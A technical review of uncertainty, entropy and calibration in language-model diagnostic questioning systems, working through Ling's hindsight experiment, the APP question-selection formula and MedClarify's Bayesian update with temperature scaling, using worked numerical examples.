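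A pooled ECE can hide differences between turns. Suppose a model always gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 0.90, and that diagnosis is right 30% of the time on early turns and 90% of the time on late ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 60%, so a temperature that lowers every 0.90 to 0.60 brings the pooled ECE to zero. The early probabilities are then still twice as high as they should be, and the late ones, which were correct before, are 30 points too low. Fitting a separate T for early and late turns would fix both, provided there are enough labelled cases at each stage.

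## Why uncertainty can stay flat while the patient answers questions

Wong and colleagues attribute static entropy to models that write new scores at every turn and tend to anchor on the same few findings. An experiment on 181 cases and the algebra of a published rule for choosing questions suggest other causes.

### Entropy over twelve requests

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, compared two ways of supplying evidence to a language model. In ordinary questioning, which Ling calls foresight, the model starts with a short description of the patient and requests one piece of information at a time, such as a symptom or a test result. A simple program compares the wording of each request with the facts in the case file and returns the best match, if there is one. In hindsight, the model reads every fact in the file, but not the diagnosis, and ranks the facts by usefulness. Ling then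 reveals the facts in that order.

The hindsight method is meant to show how the same model responds when the evidence is good. No clinic could use it, since nobody can rank test results before they exist. The model had diagnosed all 181 cases correctly from the complete file, so wrong answers it gives with only part of the file are unlikely to come from a simple lack of medical knowledge.

After each request, the model named the most likely disease in a new call that included the facts so far but not its earlier diagnoses. At the start and after 3, 6, 9 and 12 requests, the model also divided a probability of 1 among 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses and "other" in a separate call, and the entropy was calculated from these probabilities. The candidates always included the correct diagnosis and stayed the same throughout a case, so changes in the list's length could not affect the entropy.

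Under ordinary questioning, accuracy was 18.8% after one request, 33.1% after three, 42.0% after six and 52.5% after twelve. With hindsight, it was 55.8% after one fact and 73.5% after three, and it ended at 77.3%. The table shows the average changes in entropy, in bits with 95% intervals in brackets, and in the probability of the correct diagnosis.

| Requests | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, hindsight | Correct diagnosis, ordinary | Correct diagnosis, hindsight |
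|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −0.06 (−0.32 to 0.20) | −0.44 (−0.68 to −0.20) | +0.075 | +0.298 |
| 3 to 6 | −0.15 (−0.40 to 0.09) | −0.03 (−0.22 to 0.15) | +0.086 | +0.053 |
| 6 to 9 | −0.10 (−0.31 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.16) | +0.076 | +0.034 |
| 9 to 12 | +0.08 (−0.13 to 0.29) | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.05) | −0.027 | −0.036 |

Ling's main text names GPT-5.5 as the model in this experiment, but the appendix lists DeepSeek V3.2 as the model that asked, ranked and diagnosed, with GPT-5.5 as the grader (GPT-5.4 in one passage). The appendix is probably right, because it gives detailed settings for DeepSeek V3.2 and treats GPT-5.5 as an alternative model when testing the ranking step. The two also conflict on the 181-case accuracy test, which stopped at six requests according to the appendix but continues to twelve in the main results. In a subset of 140 cases that did run to twelve requests,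 accuracy rose from 15.7% to 47.9%.

With hindsight, the first three facts lowered the entropy by 0.439 bits, and it changed little afterwards. Under ordinary questioning, every interval for the entropy change includes zero, but the intervals are too wide to distinguish constant entropy from a slow decline. The average changes add up to a fall of 0.31 bits over the first nine requests and 0.23 bits over all twelve.

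Over the same nine requests, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 0.24, a rise clearly above zero in each of the three intervals. Probability can move to the correct disease without a matching fall in entropy, because entropy doesn't depend on which disease has which probability. For the patient with the swollen calf, the update for fever raised the entropy from 0.88 to 1.10 bits, but if she has cellulitis, the new list is much better because it gives that disease a higher probability.

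Flat entropy with rising accuracy is also a sign of poor calibration. In a calibrated model, the average probability of the leading diagnosis equals the accuracy, so here it would have risen from about 19% after one request to about 52% after twelve. With around ten candidates, that rise would normally cut the entropy sharply. The comparison is rough because the accuracy and the probabilities come from separate calls. The model may have been overconfident from the start, so its entropy had little room to fall as its diagnoses improved.

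### How much evidence the requests brought in

Many requests brought no new evidence. Of the model's 1,086 requests in the first six turns, 58.7% returned a new fact, 25.3% returned a fact the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the file. The share that returned a new fact fell from 90.6% on the first request to 41.4% on the sixth. The model had 2.09 facts on average after three requests and 3.52 after six.

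The matching program causes some of these failures. In one case, the model asked for a blood count and markers of inflammation, and the program returned the patient's blood pressure. The blood pressure counted as a new fact even though it didn't answer the question. A real patient or laboratory would respond differently, so 58.7% is not an estimate of how often questions bring new information in a clinic.

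To test whether the number of facts explained the gap in accuracy, Ling also limited the hindsight method to as many facts as ordinary questioning had obtained in the same case. At three requests, this limit lowered hindsight accuracy from 73.5% to 63.0%, still far above the 33.1% under ordinary questioning. So the choice of facts mattered more than their number. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not obtain the fact that the hindsight ranking put first.

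The hindsight ranking has an unfair advantage, because a model that has read the whole file can often infer the diagnosis and then choose the facts that support it. Some of the early fall in entropy therefore comes from the design of the test. Still, the fall shows that the model can concentrate its probabilities when it receives strong evidence.

### Large changes in the wrong direction

A distribution can change a lot without giving the correct diagnosis much more probability. Ling measured the size of each change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no disease in common. Over the first three requests, in cases with at least one new fact, the divergence averaged 0.53 bits under ordinary questioning and 0.63 bits with hindsight. The probability of the correct diagnosis rose by only 0.08 under ordinary questioning,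 compared with 0.30 with hindsight.

In one case, a 60-year-old man had been short of breath for a year because of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. The first three requests established that he had no recent fever, chest pain, wheeze or cough, and that exertion made the breathlessness worse. These answers changed the distribution by 0.855 bits, but the probability of silicosis fell by 0.05. The top three facts in the hindsight ranking were a characteristic calcification of the lymph nodes, a pattern of fine nodules in the lungs and long exposure to silica. These changed the distribution slightly less, by 0.759 bits, but raised the probability of silicosis by 0.85.

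Single cases like this should be interpreted cautiously because the probabilities were unstable. When Ling repeated the measurement with the same evidence, the leading diagnosis changed 37.5% to 52.9% of the time, and the average divergence was 0.37 to 0.45 bits. Much of the 0.53 bits under ordinary questioning could therefore be noise. Random errors partly cancel in an average over 181 cases, so the average rise in the probability of the correct diagnosis is better evidence than any one patient's numbers.

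Entropy was harder to measure consistently than the probability of the correct diagnosis. In a separate check, Ling repeated the request for 120 sets of evidence. The rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.87 for the probability of the correct diagnosis but only 0.56 for entropy. Such noise widens the intervals and can hide a real decline in entropy.

The way a program obtains probabilities may affect how steady they are. Feng and colleagues, who read the probabilities of answer letters directly instead of asking for written numbers, changed the order of the evidence in their MedEVM cases. They compared the distributions at the turn when both versions contained the same, sufficient evidence. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was at most 0.06 bits for any model, much smaller than in Ling's repeats. The two studies used different cases and mostly different models, so this is only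 weak evidence that direct readings are steadier. The decisions still varied, with the two versions ending differently in up to 21% of these pairs, depending on the model.

Misleading evidence can also make a model more confident in a wrong diagnosis. In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues inserted a finding that favoured a chosen wrong diagnosis, in weak and strong versions. Early in a case, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. The added probability of the wrong disease remained after all the original evidence had arrived. Entropy could fall as expected throughout such a consultation. *EviDx* (2026), which measures diagnostic uncertainty by entropy, gives a related warning that a model may report a confident belief before it has enough evidence about the patient.

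### A score that is the same for every question

A system can also predict, before the patient answers, that entropy will stay flat. *Ask Patients with Patience* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes APP, a medical assistant that chooses each question by predicting how much entropy will remain after the answer. At each turn, APP matches the patient's words to symptoms in the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. A language model uses the manual and the conversation so far to write a probability for each possible disease. It then proposes up to five questions and generates two to five possible answers to each.

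For every disease, APP estimates how likely a patient with that disease is to give each answer. In the example that Zhu and colleagues use, a dizzy patient might reply "I feel light-headed" with a probability of 0.4 if the cause is a drop in blood pressure on standing, and 0.1 if it is vertigo. APP combines these numbers with the current disease probabilities to predict the distribution after question q:

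P(d | q) = Σₗ P(rₗ | d) × P(d) / Σₖ Σₗ P(rₗ | k) × P(k)

Here rₗ is one of the possible answers, and k runs over the diseases. APP computes the entropy of this predicted distribution for each question and asks the question with the lowest entropy.

The formula adds up the answers before it computes the entropy, and this removes the information. A patient with disease d must give some answer, so if the list of answers is complete, their probabilities sum to 1:

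Σₗ P(rₗ | d) = 1 for every disease d

The top of the fraction is then P(d) × 1, or simply P(d). The bottom is the sum of P(k) over all diseases, which is 1. The result is

P(d | q) = P(d)

The predicted distribution is the same as the current one for every question, so every question gets the same score. For the patient with the swollen calf, questions about fever and about her favourite colour would both score 0.88 bits. If the program follows the published formula, which question it asks depends on how it breaks ties.

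In practice the scores may differ because the formula does not force the model's estimates to add up to 1, but the differences then reflect errors in the sums. Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely. For some question, the model estimates probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" under A, and 0.6 and 0.2 under B. The estimates sum to 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so APP predicts probabilities of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. But dividing the estimates by their sums gives 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no" under both diseases, so the answer cannot help tell A from B. A question with "yes" rates of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and "no" rates of 0.1 and 0.9, would separate them well, but APP would choose the useless question because the better one scores higher, at 1 bit.

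### The expected entropy of a question

The correct calculation keeps the answers separate. It finds the posterior after each possible answer, computes the entropy of each posterior and only then takes the average, weighting each answer by how likely it is:

expected entropy = Σₗ P(rₗ) × H(d | rₗ)

For the two equally likely diseases, A and B, with "yes" rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the patient says "yes" half the time. A "yes" gives a posterior of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and a "no" gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both posteriors have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. APP's formula averages the two posteriors before computing the entropy, which gives 0.5 and 0.5 again, so it predicts 1 bit.

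Under the invented rates used earlier, the patient with the swollen calf has a 16% chance of reporting a fever, which would raise the entropy from 0.88 to 1.10 bits. Without a fever, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.74 bits. The weighted average of the two entropies is 0.80 bits, a drop of 0.09 when calculated before rounding. The question is worth asking even though one of its answers would increase the uncertainty. Under Bayes' rule, the expected entropy can never be higher than the current entropy, but the entropy after a particular answer can be.

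The expected fall is the expected information gain of the question. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use it to choose questions in the guessing game Twenty Questions. They trace the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley and give a second way to calculate it:

information gain = H(answer) − Σ_d P(d) × H(answer | d)

The first term is the current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the disease were known. In the two-disease example, the terms are 1 and 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, the same as before.

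An unpredictable answer isn't necessarily informative. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the player has to identify a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the information gain is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if the player knew who it was, so the gain is 0.01. Similarly, asking a patient about a vague symptom that is about equally common in all the diseases on the list would do little to distinguish between them.

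### What APP's results show

Zhu and colleagues tested APP on 100 cases taken from real conversations between doctors and patients. A language model played each patient from a profile based on the original conversation. Over five rounds of questions, the entropy of APP's list fell from 2.46 to 1.22. For DeepSeek-v3 without APP, it went from 2.48 to 2.31, a clear example of nearly static entropy. (The base of the logarithm is not stated, so these figures may not be in bits.)

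This fall is consistent with the algebra, because APP uses the faulty formula only to choose questions. After the patient answers, the model reads the conversation and the relevant pages of the manual and writes a new distribution. The new distribution can be more concentrated even if the choice of question was arbitrary. The number of diseases on the list can also change between rounds, and a shorter list tends to have lower entropy. For example, going from five equally likely diseases to four reduces the entropy from 2.32 to 2.00 bits.

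Three experts scored the final diagnoses from 0 (unrelated to the true one) to 5 (an exact match). The table gives the average scores for diagnoses made without follow-up questions and after six rounds of them.

| System | No questions | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 3.08 | 3.17 |
| APP with DeepSeek-v3 | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Qwen-72B | 2.89 | 3.07 |
| APP with Qwen-72B | 3.06 | 3.14 |

With DeepSeek-v3, APP led by 0.42 points after six rounds, but it already led by 0.27 before asking anything. Access to the manual is a likely reason for that initial lead. The questions added 0.24 points for APP and 0.09 for the plain model. With Qwen-72B, they added 0.08 for APP and 0.18 for the plain model. These results are not evidence that the selection rule finds better questions. A direct test would choose at random among the same candidate questions and leave the rest of APP unchanged, but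 Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison.

With DeepSeek-v3, APP's entropy roughly halved while its score rose by only a quarter of a point. The two measures have different scales, so they needn't change in proportion. But without a measure of calibration, nobody can tell how much of the extra confidence was justified.

### Three causes of static entropy

Entropy may hardly change after an answer because the answer was uninformative. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf says that it is her left leg, and each disease affects the left leg half the time. All three likelihoods are 0.5, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Entropy should stay the same here, since lowering it would add confidence without evidence. It should also stay the same after the requests in Ling's study that returned an old fact or nothing. In these cases the system needs better questions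 rather than a different way of updating.

Uncertainty can also stay flat because the model doesn't react to an informative answer. A fever, for example, should make cellulitis almost as likely as DVT, but the model may again write 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 after the patient reports one. In the guessing game, Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed answers that contradicted earlier replies, especially as the conversation grew longer. They therefore check each proposed answer against every earlier reply and discard any that contradict one.

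Ling found signs of the same weakness in diagnosis. In 38 instances, the model received the top fact in the hindsight ranking while its diagnosis was wrong, and in 15 of them its next diagnosis was also wrong. One fact isn't always enough for a diagnosis, so a further experiment provides stronger evidence. Ling took 114 cases in which the model was wrong after three requests and had not obtained the top fact. In 53 of them, the model reached the right diagnosis when given only the initial description and that fact. When Ling instead added the fact after the evidence the model had already gathered, it was right in only 18 of the 53. The earlier, less useful facts apparently weakened the effect of the decisive one.

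The size of that effect is uncertain. Across all 114 cases, adding the top fact corrected 16.7% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 5.3% for another fact from the same file. In a later run on a partly different set of cases, adding the top fact after three requests corrected 47.4%, compared with 10.5% for the other fact. Whether the diagnosis was right also changed between repeated calls about one time in ten, so some of the 53 cases may have seemed solvable from one fact by chance.

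The remaining cause is a scoring rule that cannot measure the change. APP's formula is the extreme case, because when the answer lists are complete, it returns the current entropy for every question. Entropy has a milder form of the problem, because it stays the same when two diseases swap probabilities. A restricted scale can also hide changes. For example, MedClarify's prompt sets a minimum score of 0.1 for every disease it lists.

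Failed consultations suggest that poor questions and weak reactions to evidence are both common. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) classified 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini-2.5-Flash reached a wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or gave general advice about further tests even after it had enough evidence. These percentages don't show what causes flat entropy, since they describe only failed consultations and a model can hedge in its wording while its probabilities change.

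A developer can find the cause by adding a decisive fact to the case and checking both the entropy and the full list of probabilities. If the probabilities shift towards the right disease but the entropy doesn't change, the problem is the entropy measure. If the list doesn't change either, and repeated calls rule out a change masked by noise, the model isn't reacting to the fact. If both change after the added fact but not after the patient's real answers, the questions are probably the problem. Bayesian updating can help directly only when the model doesn't react, and only if the likelihoods are sound. Temperature scaling with a fixed T can't help in any of these cases by itself, because it turns an unchanged list into the same flatter list at every turn.

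## MedClarify's rule: earlier rankings as the prior, then temperature scaling

Wong and colleagues designed MedClarify's update for a model that receives an informative answer and hardly changes its list. After each answer, the system multiplies every disease's probability from the previous turn by the likelihood of the answer, then flattens the result slightly. If p_old(d) is the probability of disease d before the answer e, the new probability is

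p_new(d) ∝ [P(e | d) × p_old(d)]^(1/1.1)

where ∝ means that a final division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is temperature scaling with T = 1.1. The formula needs a likelihood, P(e | d), and the paper doesn't explain how the system gets one.

### One turn of the algorithm

At the start of each turn, the language model lists five specific diseases and gives each a confidence score from 0.1 to 1. Under the prompt's scale, a score of 0.9 or above marks a disease as the expected diagnosis, 0.6 to 0.9 as possible, and anything lower as unlikely. The minimum of 0.1 is meant to keep implausible diseases off the list.

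These scores aren't yet probabilities, because they needn't add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the patient with the swollen calf scores of 0.9 for DVT, 0.7 for cellulitis, 0.6 for a ruptured cyst, 0.4 for a torn calf muscle and 0.3 for a clot in a surface vein. Dividing each score by their total, 2.9, turns DVT's 0.9, which meant "expected to be correct", into a probability of 0.31. The resulting probabilities have an entropy of 2.22 bits, close to the 2.32 bits of five equally likely diseases.

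The model then writes five candidate questions. For four of them, it is prompted to write a question that would help rule out the leading disease and confirm one of the others. The fifth is meant to find diseases that aren't on the list yet. If DVT ranks first, the question for cellulitis might be about fever, and the fifth question might be about a recent insect bite.

To compare the questions, the system has the model write two more lists of diagnoses for each, one assuming the patient says yes and one assuming no. A question's score is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is information gain, the average fall in entropy over the two answers, with a weight of 0.5. The second, weighted 0.35, is the distance between the two lists in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which favours questions that can rule out a whole group of related conditions. The third, weighted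 0.15, rewards lists that stay spread out, so that the system doesn't settle on one diagnosis too early.

MedClarify's information gain gives "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, whereas the standard version weights each answer by its probability. For the patient with the swollen calf, the question about fever had a standard expected gain of 0.09 bits, because a fever would raise the entropy but has only a 16% chance. With equal weights, the gain is −0.04 bits. An irrelevant question, with a gain of zero, would score higher on this term, though the other two terms could still reverse the choice.

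The patient answers the selected question. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the patient is another language model with access to the full case file, and it may reveal only one piece of information per question. A further model adds the answer to the case description. MedClarify then performs the Bayesian update, scales the result with T = 1.1 and checks whether to stop. The consultation ends when the leading disease has a probability above 0.97, when it leads the runner-up by more than 0.85, or after ten turns. The output is the list of five diseases with their probabilities.

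The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B with a sampling temperature of 0.3, a setting separate from the T of 1.1.

### The reason for keeping the earlier ranking

Wong and colleagues argue that simply adding each answer to the case description and asking for fresh scores isn't enough. They write that a model that scores independently at every turn tends to anchor on the same few salient findings and may disregard its earlier inferences. The ranking can then change inconsistently from turn to turn, and evidence for or against a disease doesn't accumulate.

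In the running example, the salient finding is the swollen, painful calf, which the description includes at every turn. A model that bases its scores mainly on that finding will keep DVT at the top with about the same score, whatever the patient says about fever. This fits the cases in Ling's study in which a decisive fact failed to correct a wrong diagnosis after the model had gathered less useful facts.

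Bayes' rule updates the list of diagnoses according to how likely the new answer is under each one. If fever is five times as common in cellulitis as in DVT, a fever multiplies the odds of cellulitis against DVT by five, however striking the calf is. This works only if the likelihood describes the new answer. If the same model estimates the likelihood by reassessing the whole case, it can give the calf too much weight again, and that error will carry into the updated probabilities.

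The fresh scores are also less independent than the argument implies. MedClarify's scoring prompt includes the earlier questions and answers, along with an instruction to try to rule out diseases from the model's previous differential diagnosis, so the model already receives the earlier ranking as text. The update adds a numerical link to that ranking, which applies even if the text has no effect on the model's scores.

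The phrase "historical diagnoses" in one of the paper's figures refers to this earlier ranking. Wong and colleagues define the prior as the current belief about the differential diagnosis before the new evidence, and they describe the update as a way of retaining information from previous turns. The algorithm does not count how often a disease occurred among past patients or in the paper's 469 cases, which are used to test the system.

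In the MedClarify paper's analysis of entropy, all candidate diagnoses start with equal probability, 0.20 each for a list of five. A system that used past-patient frequencies would have started by giving common diseases higher probabilities than rare ones. How common a disease is can still affect MedClarify's results, but only through what the language model has learned about it and reflects in its scores.

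Wong and colleagues mention that the choice of prior can add domain knowledge. A clinic could start the calculation from its own counts of past patients and leave the rest of the rule unchanged, though MedClarify as tested doesn't do this.

### Diseases that join the list late

The five diseases can change from one turn to the next, and a disease that wasn't on the previous list has no prior for Bayes' rule to use. A prior of zero would exclude it permanently, since zero times any likelihood is zero. A very small prior would be almost as bad. If DVT has a probability of 0.80 and a new disease starts at 0.001, the next answer would have to be 800 times as likely under the new disease to make the two equally probable.

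MedClarify gives a newly listed diagnosis the average prior of the existing diagnoses. Suppose the current probabilities are 0.80 for DVT, 0.08 for cellulitis, 0.05 for a ruptured cyst, 0.04 for a torn muscle and 0.03 for a clot in a surface vein. The model then replaces the surface clot with a muscle abscess. The abscess starts at 0.20, because five probabilities that add up to 1 always average 0.20. An answer four times as likely under an abscess as under DVT would then make the two diagnoses equally probable.

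After renormalisation, DVT has 0.68, the abscess 0.17 and cellulitis 0.07. (If the average covers only the four diseases that stayed on the list, the abscess gets exactly 0.20 and DVT 0.66.) The newly added abscess is already in second place, with more than twice the probability of cellulitis, before the system has used the latest answer. It starts this high because the list is short. On a list of ten diseases, the average would have been 0.10.

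Giving a diagnosis added late a generous starting probability has some merit. The model listed the abscess after reading all the evidence so far, which is some reason to take it seriously, and a system that can't promote late additions will miss diagnoses that only become plausible after several questions. But a weak late addition gets the same boost as a strong one. Each addition also lowers the leading diagnosis's probability, here by 12 percentage points, which can prolong the consultation.

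Wong and colleagues don't say what happens to a disease that leaves the list and comes back. If it counts as new, a disease that the evidence had pushed down to 0.01 could return at about 0.20, and the effect of that evidence would be lost. The same could happen if the model writes "DVT" on one turn and "venous thrombosis of the leg" on the next, and the program doesn't recognise them as one disease. MedClarify maps disease names to standard codes, which takes care of synonyms, but Wong and colleagues describe this mapping as part of choosing questions and don't say whether the update uses it.

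### The missing likelihood

The paper defines the likelihood in the usual way but gives no formula for it. To score diseases, MedClarify prompts the model for its confidence that each disease is the right one, which is a different quantity from the likelihood.

A developer could fill the gap in several ways. The program could ask the model how often patients with each disease would give this answer, as the APP assistant does when it evaluates questions. It could treat the new scores from the next turn as the likelihood. Or it could reuse the lists the model wrote while choosing the question, since one of them already assumes the answer the patient then gave.

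Of these choices, only a direct question about the answer produces an estimate of P(e | d). Fresh scores and simulated lists describe how likely each disease is given the whole case, so they already include the earlier findings. Multiplying them by the earlier ranking counts those findings twice.

The code would show which method MedClarify uses. The paper mentions a repository containing the test-case identifiers, but the preprint's public record doesn't link to it. That record lists only one version, from 19 February 2026, so no later revision clarifies the method. Wong and colleagues' institute, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, also lists the work as a preprint and links only to that record.

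### What a scale from 0.1 to 1 allows

The calculations from here on are an illustration, not a reconstruction of MedClarify. They use the fresh scores as the likelihood because those are the only numbers for each disease that the system certainly has at every turn.

The most decisive list the prompt permits has a score of 1 for one disease and 0.1 for each of the other four. The total is 1.4, so the leading disease gets 1 / 1.4 = 0.714 and the others get 0.071 each. The entropy is

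H = 0.714 × log₂ 1.4 + 4 × 0.071 × log₂ 14 = 1.43 bits

No other permitted set of scores has a lower entropy. Two diseases at 1 and three at 0.1, for example, give 1.63 bits, and equal scores give the maximum of 2.32 bits. The entropy of the normalised scores can therefore vary by at most 0.89 bits, however much the model learns about the patient.

More typical scores cover even less of the band. The list from the start of this section, with 0.9 for DVT and 0.7 for cellulitis, had an entropy of 2.22 bits. Suppose a later answer strongly supports DVT, and the model writes 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of DVT rises from 0.31 to 0.50, but the entropy falls only to 1.92 bits. Someone who watched only the entropy might conclude that the answer had barely changed the probabilities.

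The scale also prevents a single set of scores from meeting MedClarify's thresholds. The top probability cannot exceed 0.714, below the threshold of 0.97, and the largest possible lead is 0.64, below the threshold of 0.85. A system that applied the same stopping tests to fresh, normalised scores without updating would therefore ask all ten questions in every consultation.

### Two turns worked through

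Multiplying the scores over successive turns removes the ceiling. Suppose the five candidate causes of the swollen calf start at 0.20 each, and the model gives DVT a score of 1 and the others 0.1 on two turns in a row. Each update multiplies DVT's probability relative to each other disease by 10. After two turns the ratio is 100 to 1, so DVT has a probability of 100 / 104 = 0.96.

That is the result without temperature scaling. With T = 1.1, the first ratio of 10 shrinks to 10^(1/1.1) = 8.11. The next update raises it to 81.1, and scaling reduces it to 54.4, which gives DVT a probability of 54.4 / 58.4 = 0.93. The table shows the distribution after each step.

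| Step | DVT | Each other disease | Lead | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 2.32 |
| Turn 1, after the update | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| Turn 1, after scaling | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| Turn 2, after the update | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Turn 2, after scaling | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Updating lowers the entropy by 0.89 bits on the first turn and 1.21 bits on the second, and scaling then raises it by 0.14 and 0.13 bits (calculated before rounding). Any fall in entropy over a MedClarify consultation comes from the evidence and the update, because scaling with a T above 1 never lowers it.

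An update can also raise the entropy, as it should when the evidence conflicts. Suppose that on turn 2 the model gives cellulitis a score of 1 and DVT and the rest 0.1 each. The update raises the entropy from 1.58 to 1.67 bits, and scaling raises it to 1.75, with cellulitis at 0.46 and DVT at 0.38. If each turn's scores were used alone, the leading diagnosis would switch from DVT at 0.71 to cellulitis at 0.71, but the entropy would stay at 1.43 bits and not reflect the change.

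Cellulitis ends up slightly more probable than DVT in this example because scaling has weakened the evidence for DVT twice and the evidence for cellulitis only once. Without scaling, they would be equally probable.

Wong and colleagues write that the scores only have to rank the candidates meaningfully and needn't be calibrated. That holds within one list, but when scores from different turns are multiplied together, their sizes can affect which candidate leads. If DVT and cellulitis score 1.0 and 0.8 on one turn and 0.5 and 0.6 on the next, the products are 0.50 and 0.48, so DVT leads. If they score 0.9 and 0.8, then 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.45 and 0.72, so cellulitis leads, even though the ranking on each turn is the same as before. The sizes of the scores also determine when the consultation stops.

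### Which stopping test fires first

In the two-turn example, the consultation ends on turn 2 because DVT's lead of 0.91 exceeds the 0.85 threshold, although its probability of 0.93 is below the 0.97 threshold. Without scaling, the lead would have been 0.95 and the probability 0.96, so the same test would have ended the consultation on the same turn.

If both tests use the same normalised probabilities, the 0.97 test is redundant. When the leading disease has more than 0.97, the others share less than 0.03, so its lead is more than 0.94 and already passes the 0.85 test. The leader needs more than 0.88 to pass the lead test if the other four diseases share the remainder equally, and more than 0.925 if a single rival has all of it. The system therefore stops, in effect, at around 90%, although it is described as stopping at 97%.

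This also matters for T, because Wong and colleagues say they set it to 1.1 to keep the top probability from becoming too peaked, and so delay stopping at 0.97. Any delay has to come through the lead test instead, and its length depends on how strongly the scores favour the leading disease. The next table assumes that the model gives the same scores on every turn and gives the four other diseases equal scores.

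| Leader's score and the others' | Last turn without scaling | Final top probability | Last turn with T = 1.1 | Final top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.96 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 4 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 and 0.45 | 5 | 0.89 | 8 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 9 | 0.91 | 10 (the limit) | 0.75 |

With strong evidence, scaling adds no questions. It makes the largest difference with moderate evidence, where it takes three more questions for the lead to become wide enough. With weak evidence, the scaled consultation reaches the ten-turn limit with a top probability of 0.75, while the unscaled version would have stopped one turn earlier at 0.91.

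The table also shows that the update can raise confidence without new evidence. In every row the model gives the same scores each turn, as it would if the answers had no effect on its output, yet the probability of the leading disease keeps rising. Multiplying by these scores each turn counts the same evidence repeatedly unless the likelihood reflects only new information. Temperature scaling slows the rise but doesn't prevent it.

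### How strong T = 1.1 is

Applying T = 1.1 once changes the probabilities very little. With two diseases at 0.97 and 0.03, the odds are 32.3 to 1. Raising them to the power 1/1.1 gives 23.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. If diagnoses given a 97% probability were right only 70% of the time, correcting them in one step would take a T of about 4.1. For comparison, Saley and colleagues fitted temperatures of 4.99 and 6.85 to their diagnostic network.

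The effect grows over a consultation because MedClarify scales after every turn, which shrinks the earlier evidence again each time. On the log-odds scale, the newest answer has a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.91. Its weight falls to 0.83 after one more turn, and the first answer in a ten-turn consultation ends with a weight of 0.39. Ten equally strong answers together count as much as 6.1 unscaled ones.

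So T = 1.1 both flattens the distribution and gradually reduces the influence of earlier evidence. Discounting earlier evidence may be useful if early answers were misleading or the model judged them badly, but it is harder to justify for a fact that stays true, such as a positive blood test on the first turn. It also makes the result depend on the order in which evidence arrives, whereas Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods gives the same result in any order.

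Wong and colleagues also did not derive the value of T from patients' outcomes. For temperature scaling, they cite Guo and colleagues and *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), which is about models that have to work across different populations. Both papers fit T to labelled cases. MedClarify omits this step, so the name "temperature scaling" is not by itself evidence that its probabilities are calibrated. Wong and colleagues do report a lower calibration error than a simpler system's, but they did not fit T to achieve it.

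Fitting the temperature would be easy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single best temperature as long as the model gets at least one labelled case wrong, so a simple search will find it. They also describe choosing T so that the average top probability equals the accuracy. Suppose many consultations ended with the list from the two-turn example, with 0.93 for the leading diagnosis and the rest shared equally, and the leading diagnosis was right in 60% of them. A further scaling with T = 2.23 would lower the 0.93 to 0.60.

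Fitting the temperature inside the loop is harder. A different T changes when the consultation stops, and by changing the probabilities it can also change which questions the system asks. A developer therefore has to rerun every case for each candidate value and can't test several values on one set of finished consultations. It would be simpler to leave 1.1 in the loop to delay stopping and fit a separate temperature to the final lists, using cases excluded from the evaluation. That second temperature could correct the reported probabilities without affecting the questions or the order of the diagnoses.

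## What MedClarify's experiments show

Wong and colleagues report that MedClarify's probabilities match its accuracy much better than those of a simpler questioning system. However, none of their experiments shows whether the Bayesian update, the temperature or something else caused the difference.

### 469 cases with most details hidden

The test set has 170 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge (a diagnostic quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*), 129 from MediQ (a benchmark for medical questioning), and 170 from MedQA (a collection of medical exam questions). In the main experiment, the system starts each consultation with only the patient's demographic details and main symptom, and can ask up to ten questions to find out the rest, including examination findings and test results. One language model plays the patient, and another judges whether the final diagnosis is correct.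 Wong and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, using Llama-3.3-70B for the main results.

The experiments compare MedClarify with two simpler systems. One gives a diagnosis without asking any questions. Like MedClarify, the other, the plain multi-turn baseline, asks up to ten questions, but at each turn the model writes only one question that might rule out its current diagnoses, rather than comparing several candidate questions.

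The three datasets are not fully independent. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) created the MediQ benchmark by converting cases from MedQA and a smaller dermatology collection. Agreement between the MediQ and MedQA results is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between results from unrelated datasets.

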